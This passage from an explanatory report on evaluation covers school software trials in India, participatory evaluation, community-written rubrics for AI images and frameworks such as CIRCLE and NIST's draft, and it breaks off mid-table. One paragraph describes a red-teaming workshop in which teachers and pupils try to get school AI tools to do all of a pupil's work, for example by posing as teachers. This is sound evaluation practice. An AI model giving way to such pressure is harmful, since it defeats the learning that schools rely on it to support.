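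Educational software in India illustrates how much context can matter. Linden (2008), in *Complement or Substitute?*, studied a maths program at Gyan Shala, a network of charity-run schools in Gujarat. Pupils attended for three hours a day and followed a tightly scripted curriculum, and the software gave them exercises to match the day's lesson. The charity planned to offer it outside school hours, but local administrators in two districts ran it in class, so pupils worked at the computers instead of taking part in lessons. Linden had randomly chosen which of the 23 schools in those districts got the software, and pupils with it ended up 0.57 standard deviations behind those without it.

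The following year the charity ran the program before or after school in 37 schools elsewhere, again with random assignment. This time pupils with the software were 0.28 standard deviations ahead, mainly because of large gains among the weakest and oldest children. Although each trial was randomised, schools weren't randomly assigned to lose or keep teaching time. The second trial's schools were also in more urban places, and it ran for a whole year instead of half of one. Linden's explanation, that the software was a poor substitute for the teaching it displaced, is plausible given the size of the gap, but these other differences may also have contributed.

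Software can help pupils learn more even when it replaces lesson time instead of adding to it. In *Adapting for scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2025) tested the Mindspark software in public schools in Rajasthan, where it replaced between a quarter and a half of maths and Hindi lesson time. Forty schools with about 6,500 pupils received the software, and another forty served as the comparison. After 18 months, pupils with Mindspark were 0.22 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.20 ahead in Hindi. The maths gain was about half of what the comparison pupils had learned in the same period.

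The software's effect probably depends on what it replaced. In the Rajasthan schools, the average eighth-grader was working at fourth-grade level in maths, and pupils in the same grade ranged from second-grade to eighth-grade level. Many of them could not follow a lesson based on the eighth-grade textbook, whereas Mindspark gave each pupil work they could do. The Gyan Shala program followed the class lesson instead, and it seems to have replaced good lessons. In Pawson and Tilley's terms, the context for Mindspark is a class taught far above most pupils' level, the mechanism is practice at the right level, and the outcome is faster learning.

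Another trial helps test whether personalisation is the mechanism. Ganimian and de Barros (2023), in *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, gave some pupils in Indian public schools exercises at their own level, while others could use only the exercises for their grade. After nine months the groups did not differ on average, but pupils who started out weak did 0.22 standard deviations better with exercises at their own level. This supports the idea that personalised work helps pupils who are far behind, but casts doubt on it as an explanation for gains among pupils at all levels, such as those Muralidharan and Singh found in Rajasthan.

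However, the Rajasthan pupils did no better in their school exams. The researchers' tests covered everything from basic skills upwards, while the exams tested grade-level material. That material was still too hard for many pupils, and teachers now had less time to cover it. An official who looked only at exam results would have concluded that the project had failed.

An evaluator of an AI tutor should find out what pupils would otherwise be doing with the time, and how good that alternative is. It would also help to choose schools that differ in the conditions the tutor is likely to depend on. Evaluators could then write down beforehand where they expect it to work and where they don't, because it is too easy to invent a mechanism afterwards for whatever pattern appears.

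### Rossi's iron law

Mindspark's results are far better than usual. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, reviewed two decades of American social programmes and proposed an "iron law" that the best guess for the measured effect of any large programme is zero. His "stainless steel law" added that the better an evaluation's design, the more likely it is to find no effect. Rossi attributed this to selection. People who sign up for a programme, or whom its managers pick, are often already improving, and in a weakly designed evaluation, their progress looks like an effect of the programme.

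Rossi attributed most failures to the programmes themselves and gave three causes. The designers may have misunderstood the problem, chosen the wrong remedy, or delivered a good remedy badly. An AI tutor would fail for the first reason if pupils were behind in maths mainly because they missed school. It would fail for the second if they attended but couldn't learn from written explanations, and for the third if the school's laptops didn't work. An evaluator should check for these causes in that order, because working laptops won't help if pupils are missing school.

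The laws were partly a joke, and Rossi listed many exceptions, including psychotherapy, family planning clinics and training for women returning to work. In a later talk, *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) admitted that the laws rested on an impression from reading many evaluations and withdrew them as originally stated, but still believed that most impact evaluations find little or no effect. Brown (2023), in the published version of the lecture, similarly calls the iron law somewhat overstated but adds that failures far outnumber successes.

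There are better numbers for schools. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, collected 141 large British and American trials covering more than 1.2 million pupils. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations. The confidence intervals were 0.30 wide on average, or roughly 0.15 either side of the estimate. A typical trial that measured an effect of 0.06 therefore couldn't rule out a small harm, or a benefit as large as Mindspark's in Rajasthan. So effects are small on average, but many trials that "found no effect" were too imprecise to show whether there was one. A zero also means only that a programme did no better than what the comparison group received, which may have been decent teaching.

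Brown describes using this history by treating zero as the starting guess and revising it with new evidence. If the effects of similar programmes vary around zero with a standard deviation of *t*, and a trial's estimate has a standard error of *s*, the revised estimate is the trial's result multiplied by *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²). In a hypothetical AI tutor trial that finds a gain of 0.20 with the average precision of the trials above, *s* is about 0.077. If *t* is 0.10, the revised estimate is about 0.13. Someone with good reason to think AI tutors differ from earlier classroom programmes could choose a larger *t*, which would shrink the estimate less.

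### Findings that nobody uses

An accurate finding does no good if everyone ignores it. According to *Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance*, Rossi's deeper worry was that evaluations weren't building the kind of knowledge that could guide policy. Weiss, who studied how officials used research, found that they seldom acted on a single study, though ideas from research gradually changed how they thought about a problem. Some evaluations never had an audience, and *Rigorous Evaluative Thinking* describes much of the work as a formality to satisfy funders.

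In the 1970s Michael Quinn Patton and colleagues followed up 20 evaluations of US federal health programmes to see how they had been used. The most important factor was whether an identifiable person had cared about the findings. Patton built *utilization-focused evaluation* on this result. The evaluator first finds the people who will use the findings and asks what they have to decide, then chooses methods. With an AI tutor, the evaluator might ask the head teacher what result would lead the school to cancel the contract. If no result would, the school could save the cost of a trial. Other traditions in evaluation object that this approach can give managers too much say over what counts as success.

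Evaluability assessment, which Joseph Wholey and colleagues developed in the same decade, is a way to check whether a programme is ready for a full evaluation. The programme's goals must be clear enough to measure, its theory of change must be plausible, and the evaluator must be able to get the data. If a school wants an AI tutor to "prepare pupils for the future", that goal is too vague to measure. An evaluator who spent a week with the usage logs might also find that almost nobody opens the tutor. Rossi recalled that in the early days of America's War on Poverty, evaluators came across "non-programs" where the organisers had delivered nothing.

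Small organisations may do better to leave impact evaluation to others. Rossi estimated in 2003 that most impact evaluations were done by agencies and firms that lacked the money or skill for them, often because a funder demanded it, and that most of the findings weren't credible. Rossi wanted funders to drop the requirement and encourage these organisations to monitor delivery and outcomes instead. By the same reasoning, a single school should probably leave the trial of its AI tutor to a ministry or a group of districts and concentrate on how its pupils use it.

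Patton later proposed *developmental evaluation* for projects that keep changing and may never have a final version, which is often true of AI products. The evaluator joins the team, watches what happens and reports back quickly enough to influence the next change. This helps the team learn, but it makes the evaluator's verdict harder for outsiders to trust, because the evaluator helped shape the project.

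The Rajasthan project combined a trial with quick feedback. Its main running cost was an assistant in each computer lab, so in the third year the organisers shared one assistant among three or four schools. Muralidharan and Singh found that pupils then spent less time on Mindspark and gained less, but the link between time on the software and test scores was as strong as before, so the problem was probably the reduced supervision rather than the software. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* that staff noticed the drop in the usage figures and worked with the schools until use recovered. By 2024–25 Mindspark was running in more than 2,200 government schools. Minutes of use are the kind of output that Bellwether warns against, but here the researchers had first checked that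 they correlated with learning.

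## Who should decide what counts as success?

The Mindspark project in Rajasthan could count as a success or a failure, depending on who judged it. Evaluators have disagreed since the 1970s about whose view should count. An evaluation's *stakeholders* are everyone who decides on, uses, is accountable for or is affected by what is being evaluated. Several schools of evaluation give stakeholders a say and differ mainly in how much authority the evaluator gives them.

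### From listening to handing over control

Robert Stake wrote in *Program Evaluation, Particularly Responsive Evaluation* (1975) that most evaluators relied too heavily on their own prior ideas of success. In *responsive evaluation*, the evaluator first watches the programme and talks to the people in it, then chooses which issues to study, and reports how people with different values judge the results. Stake estimated that such an evaluator spends 30% of the time observing the programme, compared with 5% in a conventional evaluation. Stakeholders influence the questions, but the evaluator has the final say. Stake preferred the conventional approach for checking whether a programme had kept specific promises, so a conventional evaluation would suit a school that wants to test a vendor's claims about an AI tutor.

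*Deliberative democratic evaluation* also involves stakeholders in the reasoning. *Deliberative Democratic Evaluation Checklist* (House and Howe, 2000) asks evaluators to consider the views of all major stakeholders, talk with them enough to avoid misunderstanding, and weigh the claims carefully before reaching a conclusion. Evaluators don't give all views equal weight, and they remain responsible for the conclusions.

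Ernest House used this approach in Denver from 1999, after a court appointed House to monitor how the city's schools taught pupils who didn't speak English. House (2022), in *Democratic Evaluation, Multiculturalism, and Realpolitik*, recalls that the school district and the Hispanic educators who had sued it deeply distrusted each other. House brought them together twice a year, asked both to comment on a checklist for judging schools, and discussed statistical indicators until everyone accepted them. To visit the schools, House hired two retired principals whom both sides trusted. They noticed problems House would have missed, and could explain that a principal might deliberately undercount eligible pupils because a higher count would bring in Spanish-speaking teachers and could force long-serving colleagues to transfer.

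The plaintiffs eventually asked for the data so that they could judge the schools themselves. House refused, and was ready to give up the evaluation rather than hand it over, because the two sides would probably never have agreed on a verdict. After six years the programme was almost fully in place and the two sides could work together. Latino representation on the school board had also grown during those years, so the evaluation may not have been the main cause of this progress.

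In their 1998 paper *Framing participatory evaluation*, as summarised by AcaWiki, Bradley Cousins and Elizabeth Whitmore distinguished two forms of *participatory evaluation*, in which evaluators and stakeholders do the work together. The practical form aims to get findings used, so it tends to involve people who can act on them, such as managers and staff. The transformative form aims to shift power, so it includes the people the programme is supposed to help. *Participatory Evaluation*, an article on the practical form, recommends involving a limited number of stakeholders deeply.

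Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln give the evaluator even less authority in what they call *fourth-generation evaluation*. In their *Guidelines and Checklist for Constructivist (aka Fourth-Generation) Evaluation* (2001), each stakeholder group meets in circles of 10 to 12 people to work out its claims and concerns. Representatives then negotiate across groups, while the evaluator mediates and looks for information that might narrow their differences. Unresolved issues carry over to another round. The final report includes a judgement only if the relevant stakeholders agree with it.

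In *empowerment evaluation*, which David Fetterman introduced in 1993, a programme's staff and community members evaluate their own work, with a professional evaluator as a coach. Scriven objected that self-evaluation is inherently self-serving. Fetterman replied that participants want the programme to work, often know more about its problems than outsiders do, and can still have outsiders check their findings. This reply is more convincing for formative evaluation than for summative evaluation. Teachers who study how their own pupils use an AI tutor may learn a lot, but another school shouldn't buy the tutor based on their evaluation alone.

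### Are criteria discovered or negotiated?

These schools also disagree about what criteria are. Scriven thought an evaluator could discover whether a programme was good by finding out what people needed and how well the programme met those needs. Stake joked that perhaps only Scriven could carry out the studies Scriven designed. Guba and Lincoln deny that there is an objective truth for the evaluator to find, so they want stakeholders to negotiate the criteria. They say this doesn't mean "anything goes", because new information can lead people to revise their beliefs.

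Neither view works for every criterion. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the dose is dangerous whether or not everyone agrees. Yet under Guba and Lincoln's rule, the chatbot's vendor, as a stakeholder, could keep that judgement out of the report. But a hospital cannot determine by measurement how many false alarms it should accept to avoid one missed heart attack. House and Howe take a middle position, in which people's values count but can be criticised like other findings.

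### Three communities write the criteria

Wallach and colleagues argued that explicit definitions would let more people help evaluate AI. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues tried this with three communities: blind and partially sighted people in the UK, and people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They wanted to measure "cultural appropriateness", which roughly means how well an AI image of an object respects the knowledge and values of the people whose culture the object comes from.

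The researchers chose two objects for each community. For blind participants, these were a guide cane and a braille notetaker, which is an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The objects from Kerala were the Kasavu saree, which is white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat. Those from Tamil Nadu were a board game called Pallanguzhi and a drum called the Mridangam.

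Ten blind or partially sighted people, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala took part in hour-long online workshops. They considered 10 images of each assistive device or 16 of each Indian object, some of them real photographs, with spoken descriptions for those who needed them. They said whether each image could represent the object to the general public, then listed the features that mattered most.

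The researchers used these answers to write a rubric for each object, with about 5 to 10 yes-or-no criteria. An image had to meet all of them to count as appropriate. The guide cane rubric, for example, requires a tip at the bottom and rules out wooden walking sticks, because participants didn't want people to confuse the cane with one that sighted people use.

Some of the criteria were matters of fact, and others were choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write its own rubrics for comparison, it required a braille notetaker to have a visual display, which is no use to a blind person. An expert on the devices could have corrected that mistake. Real notetakers have either a standard or a braille keyboard, but blind participants consistently preferred images with a braille one because they felt it better represented a culture based on touch, and because it fitted their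 campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. An expert would have had no special authority to make that choice.

When a researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop images, the verdict matched the majority view of participants on over 80% of the images. This is a weak test, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, because the rubrics came from those same participants' judgements. Participants also disagreed on a third of the images, and the researchers left the most divisive criteria out of the rubrics, such as whether a guide cane could have red tape on it. In Britain, red bands on a white cane show that its user is deafblind, so a detail that blind people in general disagree about could matter a great deal to a smaller group among them.

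### When a model applied the rubrics

Workshop participants can't score every image a company's model produces, so the researchers tested whether GPT-4o could apply the rubrics. They used five image generators to make 50 new images of each object, then compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of a member of the research team.

| Object | Researcher accepted | GPT-4o accepted | Agreement | Agreement if GPT-4o had rejected everything |
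|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

The first three columns of figures come from Johnson and colleagues, and the last is calculated from the researcher's acceptance rate. GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher ranged from 78% to 88%, but the researcher rejected most of the images, so a judge that rejected every one would have agreed at least as often for every object except the guide cane. GPT-4o was also too lenient about five of the six objects. The published rates imply that the researcher accepted only about a quarter of the braille notetaker images that GPT-4o accepted.

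GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended heavily on the criterion. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time about whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time about whether braille dots formed a valid pattern, and 43% about the shape of the boat's stern. It did badly on many criteria that participants considered highly important. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. Evaluators would still need to check a new judge on each criterion separately, because a judge with high overall agreement can still fail on particular criteria.

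The rubrics worked better when people applied them, because they showed what each image generator got wrong. OpenAI's GPT Image-1 mostly failed on the drum because it added decorative patterns that real drums don't usually have. Three other families of generators always left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. A developer can act on findings like these more easily than on a single score for cultural appropriateness.

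### Did participants find what experts had missed?

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) involved people earlier, to help decide what a benchmark should ask. They tested health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Five Indian civil-society organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, advised on what people ask about and what evaluators should look for. Fifteen paid data workers then wrote questions based on their own lives and scored three models' replies. Their questions covered problems such as stigma, family pressure and a lack of local services, which medical exam questions often leave out.

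The researchers also had language models score the replies. The models' scores were very stable but fell within a narrow range. The human scores varied more and were more sensitive to nuances of language, missing information and small factual differences, though some of that variation may be noise.

A study in an American school provides a clearer case of a fault that experts had missed. Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter The Chat*, used GPT-5.1 to label what pupils said to each other in maths lessons. Six current and former educators labelled a set of transcripts for comparison, and GPT-5.1 marked as off-task 92% of the remarks that they had. It also gave that label to a remark by Ximena, an eighth-grader struggling with a division problem, who told a friend that maths made her angry. When a researcher showed her the clip a few weeks later, she objected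 that she had been talking about maths, "but not in a good way".

Comparing the model with the educators' labels would not have revealed this fault, because it lay in the definition they had given the model. The fault matters to teachers because a pupil frustrated with a problem needs different help from one chatting about a video game. Only four pupils from one classroom took part, so the study shows that such faults exist but not how common they are. Guba and Lincoln warn that their kind of negotiation may exclude children, because everyone involved has to be able to communicate well enough, but Ximena needed only a video clip and a question to contribute.

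There is less evidence that participation improved the AI systems themselves. The Indian participants shaped a benchmark, and Santos-Deonizio and colleagues concluded that their coding scheme needed changing. Johnson and colleagues caution that people who help with an evaluation may see no improvement in the models. The Denver case is better evidence of a practical effect, because the district sent staff to schools that were struggling on the jointly agreed measures.

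### Objections to participation

The fifteen data workers in Hamna and colleagues' study can't represent everyone in India who might use a health chatbot. They were aged 19 to 36, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. House had a similar problem in Denver, where the lawyers for the Latino families came from other social classes and ethnic groups. The families also disagreed with Latino teachers on some points. Some immigrant parents wanted their children to learn English quickly so that they could leave school and get jobs.

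The number of participants an evaluation needs depends on what they are asked to do. One blind person is enough to point out that a braille notetaker doesn't need a visual display. Deciding how much clarity should count against completeness for every patient takes more than fifteen people. An evaluator can recruit a small, varied group to look for faults, then survey a larger, more representative sample to set priorities.

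Participants may also have no real influence. Weaver and Cousins's *Unpacking the Participatory Process* describes an evaluation of the volunteers in a Canadian hospital's palliative care unit. Three volunteers sat on the committee in charge, and one complained of being a "rubber stamp" for decisions others had already made. The committee worked through the problem, and did change its plans after a nurse argued that nurses should be surveyed too.

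Johnson and colleagues describe their own workshops as consultation and warn that consultation can become exploitative if researchers misuse the results or pay people too little. They paid British participants £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees, about £5. Evaluators can reduce the risk by telling participants at the start which decisions they will make and which they will only advise on. House notes that officials often hold public hearings just for show, and that this fools nobody. If the important decisions have already been made, it is better not to invite participants.

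A company whose image generator is used worldwide can't afford to hold workshops with thousands of communities. Johnson and colleagues suggest having a model draft each rubric and asking a few community members to check it. GPT-4o's rubric for the Kasavu saree overlapped substantially with the participants' version, so a quick check might have been enough, but the braille notetaker needed a workshop. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes pairing every aggregate metric with at least one evaluation in which affected communities help define success. This would be much easier for a hospital, which serves one area and already knows its patients.

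Most participants can't assess some technical risks. Patients can't tell whether an attacker could extract medical records from a chatbot, and a native speaker of Kannada without medical training is a better judge of whether advice is clear than of whether a dose is safe. But patients can say which failures they would find intolerable, and specialists can then test how often those failures happen. Evaluators also don't have to accept everything participants claim. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers in Denver insisted that the district was forcing pupils into mainstream classes inappropriately. House's team looked for evidence, found none, and did not adopt the claim.

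### When two groups want different things

The hardest cases are those in which two groups each have a reasonable demand and the system can't meet both. Suppose a hospital has to choose one of three settings for its chatbot, and 100 of every 1,000 people who consult the chatbot need urgent care.

| Setting | Urgent cases missed, out of 100 | People sent to the emergency department unnecessarily, out of 900 |
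|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 300 |
| Middle | 5 | 150 |
| Relaxed | 12 | 60 |

Patients prefer the cautious setting because they fear being missed. Emergency nurses prefer the relaxed one because unnecessary visits can delay treatment for seriously ill people. The hospital sets up a panel of seven nurses and five patients to decide. A panel with a clear agenda is likely to work better than a public meeting. House decided against open hearings in Denver for fear of shouting matches, and *The Many Forms of Democratic Evaluation* mentions an open forum on a controversial school science programme that failed completely.

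The panel should first find out whether facts could settle part of the dispute, as Guba and Lincoln recommend. If the hospital's current nurse helpline misses 10 urgent cases in 100, patients might accept the middle setting as an improvement. If 150 unnecessary visits would add only a few minutes to waiting times, the nurses might accept that setting too. The two groups might still disagree after seeing this evidence.

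A vote would choose the relaxed setting by seven to five. A panel of seven patients and five nurses would choose the cautious one instead. The result depends on who picked the panel, and the majority doesn't have to consider how much the minority stands to lose.

**A veto** for each group would leave the middle setting if patients blocked only the relaxed one and nurses blocked only the cautious one. But either group could block every setting except its favourite. If both did, no setting would survive and the hospital would keep its current helpline. A veto therefore favours whichever group is happier with that helpline.

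**A minimum standard for each group** requires patients and nurses to say in advance what they could accept. If patients would tolerate at most 6 missed cases and nurses at most 200 unnecessary visits, only the middle setting passes. Each group has to state its limit in terms the other can question, and the hospital can apply the same limits to the next version of the chatbot. However, the limits could rule out every setting or allow several.

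**Separate reporting** would leave the choice to the hospital's managers. The evaluator would publish both error rates for each setting and explain which setting each group prefers and why. Stake once ended an evaluation with the strongest reasonable claims for and against an educational institute and let readers decide, though he later thought each side should also have answered the other. Rebecca Johnson's doctoral thesis on AI evaluation, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), similarly argues for reporting the distribution of values instead of a single verdict. Separate reporting keeps the disagreement visible, but it doesn't protect the patients if the managers care mostly about waiting times.

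For serious harms, minimum standards seem the best of the four, because a majority that faces little risk can't simply outvote the people who would bear it. Where several settings meet the standards, separate reporting can help the managers choose among them and lets patients and nurses see what the managers gave up.

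## How can technical and social tests be planned as one evaluation?

Once patients and nurses have said how many missed emergencies they could accept from a hospital's chatbot, evaluators have to measure how many it misses. That number depends on what the chatbot tells patients and what patients do next. If one team runs a benchmark and another surveys patients, the results may be hard to combine. The benchmark might count mistakes that any patient would notice, while the survey leaves out the mistakes patients believe. Since 2023, several groups have proposed ways to plan both kinds of test together.

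### Three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, presents an early design that others have built on. It divides evaluation into three layers. At the *capability* layer, evaluators test the AI system and its parts on their own, including its outputs, training data, filters and energy use. At the *human interaction* layer, they study people using the system to see whether it works for them, whether it works better for some groups than others, and whether they rely on it too much. At the *systemic impact* layer, they study whatever the system becomes part of, from a clinic to a national economy.

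The approach comes from safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to check each part of a process for ways it could fail, then treat the combined results as a safety assessment of the whole. That suited tightly controlled processes, but it misses harm that arises from how software and people interact.

Evidence from one layer can affect how to interpret evidence from another. An evaluator can measure how much energy a model uses per answer at the capability layer, but the environmental harm also depends on the local power grid and the source of the data centre's cooling water. Some harms are too rare to show up in a study of users. If a chatbot led one in 2,000 users to put off urgent care, a study of 1,000 people would have a 61% chance of including no such case. A service with ten million users would have about 5,000 cases.

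Evaluators can work on the three layers in any order or all at once, so the layers are most useful for finding gaps in a plan. One exercise can provide evidence for two layers. In red teaming, for example, the transcripts show what the model will do, and the red teamers' experience shows how much effort it takes to misuse the model. Later work that draws on the layers includes *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on why people disagree when they label data for language models.

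### Four levels, with a reason to stop at each

Charities and governments in poorer countries often have to decide whether an AI product deserves an expensive trial. In *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, Abrol, Chia and colleagues propose four levels of evaluation for them. Evaluators normally work through the levels in order.

| Level | What evaluators measure | Who does it | When to move on |
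|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Accuracy, relevance, tone and safety of the answers, and how much they vary between runs | Developers, using model answers written by experts or typical users | The answers are reliable |
| Product | Whether people use the product as intended and come back to it | The organisation that runs it, using usage data and quick experiments | People are using it |
| User | Changes in what users know, feel and do | User researchers, using surveys, usability tests and chat logs | Users are changing in ways that should lead to the final goal |
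| Impact | Health, income, learning or other final outcomes, and their cost | Independent researchers, preferably with a randomised trial | The results inform a decision on wider use |

The example for the first level is a helpline for pregnant women, with each AI reply marked out of five for relevance, empathy and completeness. One woman has a headache, is vomiting and can't see properly. The AI offers to connect her to a nurse, and its reply scores 14 out of 15, or 93%. Another woman is upset because her mother-in-law is angry with her. The AI replies that this doesn't seem to be a medical matter, and scores 67%. The human-written answer suggests family counselling.

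As with the medical exam, a total score can hide a dangerous gap. An answer that didn't advise the first woman to get help could still score 80%, with full marks for relevance and empathy and two marks for completeness. Abrol and colleagues recommend that funders also look at separate safety measures, such as the rate of medically unsafe replies, and these should have their own pass marks.

At the product level, an organisation might test whether farmers keep using a chatty AI adviser for longer than a concise one. But usage is only an output, which is one reason to test at the user level too. At that level, researchers evaluating an AI tutor would check whether pupils set goals, track their progress and look for practice on their weak points. They could compare the tutor with a simpler program that assigns goal-setting exercises.

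These experiments compare one product with another, so a chatty adviser can beat a concise one even if neither leaves farmers better off. Abrol and colleagues require only impact-level evaluations to estimate what would have happened without the product. Their example is Letrus, an AI platform that comments on pupils' essays. Researchers tested it in a randomised trial in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Pupils with Letrus wrote more essays, had more individual contact with their teachers and did better on national writing tests. The state then expanded the platform to all its schools.

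The main argument for taking the levels in order is cost. Suppose a funder supports ten helplines, and that a model evaluation costs $5,000 and a randomised trial $300,000. Trials of all ten would cost $3 million. If the funder evaluated all ten models first and found six unreliable, it could run trials of only the other four, for a total of $1.25 million. It would also avoid exposing thousands of pregnant women to bad advice.

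But this works only if the model evaluation rejects the right six. If doctors write all the test questions, they may leave out quarrels with mothers-in-law, and a helpline that handles them badly could pass. Some social research therefore has to come before the first level, to find out what women ask. The model evaluation also needs repeating when a developer rewrites the AI's instructions to fix a problem that users reported, because the change may introduce new mistakes.

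### CIRCLE starts with people's concerns

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper from a 2026 conference, describes an evaluation that starts with the concerns of the people the system will affect, then uses them to choose the tests. The name is an acronym of the evaluation's six stages, each of which produces a document for the next.

| Stage | What evaluators do | Document |
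|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Find out what matters to people in the setting and define it | Context brief |
| Identify | Choose the tests, the participants and the data to collect | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Run the tests | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Analyse the results in light of the original concerns | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Explain the results to people who have to act on them | Stakeholder insights brief |
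| Extend | Keep watching the system in use | Continuous monitoring plan |

The documents should let a head teacher trace any figure in the findings back to the concern that prompted it.

### Context specification at a rail operator

Holmes and colleagues describe the first stage, which they call *context specification*, in more detail. In their invented example, a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees wants AI software to help it hire operations controllers, a safety-critical job. The software ranks applicants and predicts how well each would do. It also has a chatbot that human resources (HR) staff can ask about an applicant.

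The evaluators collect company policies and the vendor's documents, and interview HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. A language model can summarise the documents, but the evaluators usually have to ask people about what nobody has written down, such as how staff cut corners when they are busy. They then match each concern to a construct. The question "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" falls under productivity, and a worry about staff losing critical skills falls under over-reliance.

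Next they write down *linking mechanisms*, the ways the software's behaviour could plausibly lead to a good or bad result, much like the steps in a theory of change. For example, HR staff who are short of time may accept the top-ranked applicants by default. A chatbot summary may influence how they read the application. The ranking may also leave out skill in handling disruption, which controllers need.

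These mechanisms help the evaluators decide which questions they can answer on a computer and which require watching people. To check whether the ranking undervalues experience of handling disruption, they could submit pairs of applications that differ only in that respect. To find out how much staff defer to the ranking, they could give several screeners the same applications in different random orders. If the same applicant made the shortlist 70% of the time when ranked first and 40% when ranked tenth, the ranking would be strongly influencing the screeners. That influence could be harmless if the ranking were sound, but if the paired applications had revealed a flaw in it, staff would be unlikely to correct the flaw.

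The sample context brief lists HR screeners, a hiring manager and an operations representative as stakeholders but omits job applicants, even though Holmes and colleagues count applicants among the people affected. The interviews leave them out too. An operator following this example would define fairness based on the views of people who aren't applying for the job.

### From a worry about chatbots to a classroom test

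CIRCLE gives the example of a school where leaders, teachers and the local community worry that people will rely too heavily on a chatbot. Schwartz and colleagues turn this worry into a construct, over-reliance, defined as the possibility that teachers and students "might defer their own decisions and judgments to an educational chatbot". The evaluators then track behaviour that would indicate over-reliance, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against what pupils are supposed to learn. They can count these checks using chatbot transcripts and records of what the teacher did next.

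Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, in *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, design tests for an imaginary high school. In one field test, 14- to 16-year-olds take a short grammar and vocabulary quiz that an AI tool sets and marks. Evaluators keep the answers, the AI's feedback and all the messages. They then answer yes-or-no questions about each pupil, such as whether the pupil asked the AI if an answer was right. Occasional checking counts as reasonable, but routinely accepting the AI's verdict, even when it contradicts the pupil's own knowledge or the course materials, counts as over-reliance.

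This test works only if pupils see the AI make mistakes. If it marks 5% of answers wrongly and each quiz has ten questions, about 60% of pupils will see no mistakes, and those who check every mark and agree with it will look much like those who never check. To avoid this, the evaluators could first run an automated test to find questions that the tool marks wrongly, then put two of them in every pupil's quiz. A class that disputed 70% of the wrong marks and 10% of the right ones would be using its judgement, while one that disputed 10% of both would not be telling them apart. The pupils should get the correct answers afterwards.

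Briggs and colleagues also plan a one-day red-teaming workshop for teachers, pupils, administrators and IT staff. Participants try to get the tools to do all the work, for example by asking for a finished essay without an outline or a draft. The evaluators record which wording succeeds, whether the tools suggest that users do some of the work themselves, and whether they respond differently to someone who claims to be a teacher.

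Some details of CIRCLE could distort the results. Schwartz and colleagues want participants to receive training and a plain-language account of the system's known faults before the test. This protects participants but could make them more careful than ordinary users, which would hide over-reliance. Giving them the same training that the school plans to give everyone would reduce the problem. Schwartz and colleagues also have evaluators design the scoring rules in the fourth stage, after the tests, when they could adjust the rules to suit the results. Writing the rules at the design stage, as Briggs and colleagues do, would be safer.

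Schwartz and colleagues mention comparison groups as an option at the design stage but don't require them. These groups matter a lot when measuring over-reliance, because teachers who use an AI-written quiz without checking it may have used publishers' worksheets the same way for years. Evaluators can't tell whether the chatbot has changed how teachers check their materials unless they also observe some teachers using worksheets.

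After the tests, evaluators discuss the findings with the school and set up monitoring. A district might track differences between schools, while each school monitors staff training and teachers monitor their pupils' motivation. NIST (2026) describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI systems as nascent. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams could not sustain it alone.

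### NIST's draft framework

NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed a more general design in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft from August 2026. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation chooses "Events" and "Tools" that suit its goals and puts an AI system through them. These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST took comments until 6 October, and no final version had appeared by early December.

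*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes the framework's four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. An organisation states its objectives, decides what to measure and how, runs the tests, and works out what the results mean for its decision. NIST provides no standard list of tests because AI systems and their uses vary too much. It recommends combining several methods, including tests in real conditions, and warns about systems optimised for a particular benchmark, a concern similar to Campbell's law.

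Marks, a risk consultant, sees this flexibility as a strength because organisations easily turn a fixed list into a box-ticking exercise. But the flexibility also lets them avoid awkward questions. A rail operator whose only stated objective was faster hiring could complete all four stages without learning anything about the applicants it had rejected. Marks suggests asking what an evaluation did *not* test, which would expose that omission if the operator had to publish its answer.

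### How the designs differ

| Design | Starting point | Order of work | Does a failed technical test stop the process? | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | A risk of harm | Any order, or all at once | No | Optional |
| Four levels | The model | In sequence, with returns to earlier levels | Usually, until developers fix the fault | Required at the impact level |
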